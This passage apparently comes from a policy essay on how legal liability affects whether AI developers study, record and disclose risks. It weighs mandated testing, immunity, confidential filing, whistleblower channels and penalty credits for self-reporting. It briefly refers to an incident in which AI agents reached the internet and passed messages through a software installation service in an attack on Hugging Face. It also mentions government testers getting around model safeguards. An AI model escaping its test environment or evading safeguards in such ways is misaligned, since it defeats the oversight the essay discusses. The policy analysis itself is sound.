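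After Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026, CNBC reported that internal research could become a liability for the companies that fund it. The article, quoted on a blog by Currier, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in researchers who study their models' effects. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes growing concern that some companies will cut back on sensitive research. Neither publication gives evidence that an AI developer has done so.

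AI companies have reportedly held back unfavourable results. In April 2025 the Financial Times quoted an employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who said the laboratory had stopped researchers from publishing work that showed its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors' models. A person close to the laboratory replied that it did not block papers on security vulnerabilities. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that two members of its economics team had left. OpenAI said it had broadened the team's work. Both reports rest mainly on staff accounts, and both concern whether companies publish research, not whether they do it. An official could still demand a study that a company had completed but declined to publish.

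The risk that staff will not write down findings is harder to study. Commenters on *The 6D effect*, a post on the forum LessWrong about written warnings as evidence in court, describe lawyers telling engineers to keep awkward subjects out of email. One mentions the government's monopoly case against Google, in which prosecutors showed that the company trained staff to hold sensitive conversations in chats that were automatically deleted after 24 hours. Google responded that the government had received the material it needed. The case was about competition in search, but the same habit would leave gaps in an incident record.

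Senator Hawley and California have both used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. A cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI should have published less. So far, though, the company has kept publishing unfavourable findings, including two that California cited in its lawsuit.

### Remedies

#### Required testing

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control what companies study, it should also require disclosure, because disclosure could no longer reduce testing. Regulators rarely know enough to control research this way. For example, American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

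A fixed list of AI tests would quickly become outdated. Before the Hugging Face breach, few legislators would have thought to require tests of whether agents could pass messages through a software installation service. A law could instead name the subjects to test, such as escape from a test environment, and let experts update the methods.

A company can do the required work and still report it selectively. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from Meta and TikTok with the risk assessments that Europe's Digital Services Act requires, and found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data. Requiring tests also does little to encourage exploratory research, which remains optional and may reveal dangers that regulators didn't anticipate.

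#### Limited immunity for reported findings

Immunity makes it less risky for a company to find bad news, and there is some empirical evidence that it affects reporting. In 2008 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied an EPA programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, or if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. The study measured disclosures, so it does not show that companies did more research.

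Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* makes a theoretical case for immunity from liability for harm that nobody could have discovered before the first customers suffered it. Such immunity would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier.

Broader immunity would take compensation from victims and weaken the incentive strict liability creates. A company might also report a long list of vague concerns to protect itself in advance. A safer version would waive the state's civil penalty for a problem that the developer reported and promptly fixed, but victims could still sue and investigators could still use the underlying records.

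#### Confidential filing

Confidential filing reduces the publicity that follows a bad result. Sharing findings with officials can also help the company. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

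Even if a government office keeps its copy of a document secret, anyone who sues the company can still demand the original, and Meta's largest losses came from lawsuits. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) puts the company's recent penalties at $42 billion and notes that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades. A developer's lawyers may worry far more about a jury seeing a document than about California's Office of Emergency Services seeing it.

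Keeping disclosures confidential also removes their main benefit in Polinsky and Shavell's model, which is helping customers make better choices. Confidentiality therefore best suits research on internal models and on weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Customers have a stronger claim to findings about a product they already use.

#### Protected channels for staff

Employees can tell officials about a finding that a company has hidden or never recorded, and rewards can encourage them to. Between 2010 and 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties. Protection also matters. Aviation's confidential reporting system shows that people will admit mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. Requests like Alabama's for the names of OpenAI staff who raised concerns undermine that protection.

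But protecting whistleblowers also makes it riskier for a company to keep secrets. Lee's model predicts that a seller may test too little because it fears a whistleblower will leak a bad result. Meta's restrictions on who could read its research suggest that companies may also respond by letting fewer people see the findings. Whistleblower protection therefore works better alongside required testing, because a company then can't prevent a leak by skipping the study.

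A trusted official channel might reassure some companies, because an employee who believes that a regulator will act has less reason to leak internal documents to a newspaper.

#### Credit for prompt disclosure

A reduced penalty for self-reporting is easier to limit than immunity, because the company still faces the consequences of any harm. Under the EPA programme that Short and Toffel studied, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. SB 53 does not provide a reduction for developers that report their own violations.

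Such offers can get companies to hand over a lot of material, as the EPA's 1991 cap on penalties for late chemical reports did. But DuPont still withheld its worst finding on PFOA, so the cap did not overcome the fear of reporting it. The evidence that such offers improve companies' conduct is weaker. In 2011, Mary Evans and colleagues studied factories in Michigan, which offers both privilege and immunity for environmental audits, and found little sign that auditing improved their long-term compliance.

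For AI, the credit would have to depend on timing. A developer could earn a reduction by reporting a dangerous test result within a few days and before an outsider discovered the problem. OpenAI could have earned one by reporting the monitoring alert of 27 June, but not by announcing the breach after Hugging Face had detected the attack.
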